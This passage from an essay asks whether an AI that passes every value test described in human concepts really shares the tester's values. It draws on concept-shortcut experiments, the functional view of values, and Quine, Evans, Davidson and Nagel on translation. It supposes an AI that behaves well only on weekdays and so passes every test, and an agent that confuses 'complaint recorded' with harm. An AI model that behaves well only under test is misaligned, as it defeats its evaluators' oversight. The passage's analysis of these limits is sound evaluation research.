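Real driving scenes were much harder. With 21 concepts to recognise, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the car's actions but 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but slightly lowered the action score, to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, which may explain part of the remaining error.

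If a system learns its own rule, correcting only the rule or only the concepts isn't enough. When Bortolotti and colleagues taught the correct rule to the system that had scored 0.01 on the missing sort of pair, its score didn't change. Labelling every digit instead raised it to 0.40, and doing both raised it to 0.97. For values, a tester might likewise have to check the features φ and the weights w separately, because neither check can replace the other.

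Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, needed far fewer labels, giving their system just one labelled picture of each digit. On the task with only even or only odd pairs, it read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a method without the labelled pictures. On small Sudoku boards the figures were 99% and 32%. An older method that also used one picture per digit got 85% on the pairs task and 99% on Sudoku, so most of the benefit seems to come from the pictures.

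Sudoku shows why labelled examples help so much. A valid board with four digits stays valid under any of the 4! = 24 ways of relabelling them, so a system could learn from millions of boards without finding out which digit is which. One labelled picture of each digit would be enough to tell it. Unfortunately, this relies on the examples of a concept looking alike. Pictures of the same digit usually do, but a tenant in a cold flat doesn't look much like a tenant with a broken leg, even when both are examples of the same concept.

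The survey also describes a way to find which concepts the data don't determine. Researchers train five to ten networks to give the right answers while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. In the driving task, the networks can disagree about red lights and pedestrians but not about green lights. These disagreements show a tester which concepts to check. The method doesn't correct the concepts, though, and a few networks might agree by chance on a wrong one.

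### If the AI agreed in every possible case

Suppose the AI would choose as the tester would in every possible case, including the untested ones. On the functional view, it then has the tester's values, because having values just is being disposed to choose in certain ways. Daniel Dennett defends a similar view of belief in "True Believers" (1981), arguing that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever is going on inside.

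People already judge each other this way, without inspecting each other's brains. A difference in motive would also normally lead to a different choice in some possible situation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. His customers can't tell him from an honest man, but he might overcharge a child if nobody would ever find out. If he would be fair in every possible situation, including that one, it is hard to say in what sense he cares only about business.

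A mathematical result also supports the functional view. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among all possible gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those preferences determine a numerical value for every outcome, apart from the scale and the zero point. Two agents who agree about every gamble therefore assign the same values.

But "every possible case" covers much more than every test in human terms. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, a tester can describe 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, and a patient one could try them all. Each description still fits countless real situations. If none of the 20 concepts concerns the day of the week, an AI that behaves well only on weekdays could pass all million tests between Monday and Friday. Agreement on every description guarantees agreement in every situation only if

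AI's choice in s = f(φ_H(s))

for some function f, where φ_H(s) is the tester's description of situation s. In words, the AI's choice must never depend on anything that the description leaves out. A tester can't establish that by going through the descriptions. So even someone who accepts the functional view should answer "no" to the question of whether passing every test in human terms amounts to agreement.

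Some philosophers would say that real agreement takes more than identical choices. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block argues that it has no intelligence because it only looks up replies. By the same reasoning, a table of good decisions wouldn't have good values. The table might still satisfy a tester who only wants good decisions, but not one who wants an AI to think through a new moral problem.

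A harder case for the functional view involves features that can't occur without each other. In ordinary flat geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. If one robot collects triangles with equal sides and another collects triangles with equal angles, they want the same triangles in every possible case. A defender of the functional view can say that the robots value the same thing and differ only in method, and for most purposes that seems right. However, one robot needs a ruler and the other a protractor, so they start to make different choices if the ruler is faulty.

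"Every possible case" therefore has to include cases where the AI is mistaken and cases where it has revised its picture of the world, as in the ontological crises that de Blanc describes. With those included, the functional view is plausible, at least for a tester concerned with what the AI will do. But no one could come close to testing for agreement in every possible case.

### Quine: two translations that both fit

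In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine describes a linguist who hears "gavagai" and sees a rabbit. Quine claims that even all the evidence wouldn't settle the translation, because two translation manuals could fit everything that the speakers would be disposed to say, in any circumstances, and still be incompatible with each other. The grue problem, by contrast, arises because evidence is limited.

The linguist can find out when speakers agree to a whole sentence, but to divide the sentence into words, the linguist has to guess which expressions mean things like "same" and "another". Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks whether this is the same gavagai as that, and the speakers say yes. If the linguist has translated "same" correctly, "gavagai" can't mean "undetached rabbit part", because an ear and a foot are different parts. But if the expression the linguist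 translated as "is the same as" really means "belongs with", "gavagai" could still mean "undetached rabbit part". A change to one guess makes up for a change to the other, and Quine concludes that no fact makes one translation manual right and the other wrong.

The theory of shortcuts contains a small version of this. A system that learns its own rule could use its symbol "7" for threes and "3" for sevens, as long as its rule accounts for the swap. Ten digits can be labelled in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of which can give the same answers to every question. Bortolotti and colleagues count all of them as correct, provided that the rule undoes the relabelling. Their theorem guarantees a unique answer only if we ignore differences of the kind Quine had in mind, so it doesn't refute him.

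Gareth Evans objected in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that the strange translations wrongly predict what speakers will agree to when words combine. Shown a brown rabbit with one white foot, speakers wouldn't agree to "white gavagai", although a white undetached rabbit part is visible. A determined translator could reply that the word for "white" really means "part of a white animal". Each such repair makes the manual a worse explanation of how anyone learned the language. Evans takes this as evidence against the manual, while Quine takes it to show only that the ordinary manual is more convenient.

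A tester doesn't have to settle which of two translations is right if both fit all of an AI's dispositions to choose, because the AI will do the same thing either way. A relabelling is harmless if it would never make a difference, under new instructions as well as in the old tests. Confusing pedestrians with red lights can go unnoticed in the old tests, but a new rule containing the words "red light" would expose the mistake.

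### Davidson: no wholly alien concepts

Donald Davidson is more optimistic than Quine about whether we can understand others. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argues that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. To treat something as having concepts, we have to suppose that it has many true beliefs. But our grasp of what makes a sentence true in another language depends on translation: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. So we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

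Davidson then argues that partial differences make sense only against a background of agreement. In his example, your friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar sailing boats, so your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can decide between these explanations only by assuming that he is right about most other things. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson extends the argument to values, because you can't work out what someone wants unless much of it makes sense to you.

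If he is right, any AI that a tester can sensibly describe as choosing between options already shares many of the tester's concepts. The tester couldn't interpret the answers of a completely alien mind, so those answers couldn't count as failing the test.

Thomas Nagel denies that an idea must be nonsense if we couldn't translate it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could never understand some of what other adults know, but that knowledge would still exist. Likewise, there could be beings who understand things we never could. AlphaZero's chess may be a mild example, although the grandmasters did learn some of it.

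Even if Davidson's argument works, it gives a tester little protection. It shows only that the agent and its tester can't disagree about nearly everything, and one misplaced concept is enough to cause harm. The landlord's agent could agree with its tester about boilers, stairs, tenants and the month of January, and still mean something different by "harm". To interpret the agent at all, the tester has to read its answers in the way that makes most of them correct, which can mislead the tester into thinking they both mean the same thing by the word.

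Davidson's method is better than his conclusion here. His interpreter looks at what causes a speaker to say something, and an interpreter who did that with the self-driving car would soon notice that its "red light" signal also came on for pedestrians. This requires checking the concept itself against the world, which a test of the car's final decisions doesn't do.

### What a pass supports

If an AI passes a test, the tester knows that it chose acceptably in those cases, whatever concepts it used. If the tester drew the cases at random from some range of situations, the pass is also evidence about the rest of that range. An AI that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 random cases in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 passes are good evidence that its failure rate in that range is below 1%. Like Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's statistical test, this works whatever concepts the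 AI uses, provided that the tester judges each case correctly, the AI behaves as it would outside the test and later cases come from the same range. The last condition fails for emeralds that people will first examine after 2040, because nobody can include them in a random sample today.

To go beyond that range, the tester needs a reason to think the AI passed because it has the right concepts. One possible reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and grue-like concepts seem complicated. The digit experiments count against relying on this. On the parity task, two of the systems that learned their own rule used only two of their ten digit symbols, because telling odd from even is simpler than telling ten digits apart. Simplicity favours the intended concept only if nothing simpler passes the test. For the landlord's agent, "complaint recorded" is simpler than harm, because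 it is a single entry in a database and harm is much harder to define.

Shared training data may be a better reason to expect an AI's concepts to match ours. Language models learn from text in which people have used "green" rather than "grue" for centuries, so their training includes some of the record of past use that Goodman thought was decisive. According to the survey, such broad training should act partly like concept labels and partly like learning many tasks at once, which were among the more effective remedies. But the survey also cites evidence that these models miss some basic visual concepts, and that models writing programs to solve a task sometimes invented badly grounded symbols and still got the right answers.

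Evidence from inside the AI can help too. To go undetected, a wrong concept would then have to match the tester's in the AI's activations as well as in its choices, just as a misread digit would have to give the right product as well as the right sum. But this evidence, like any other, comes from a finite number of cases, so a pattern of activations that has tracked harm in every case so far might not track it in the next one.
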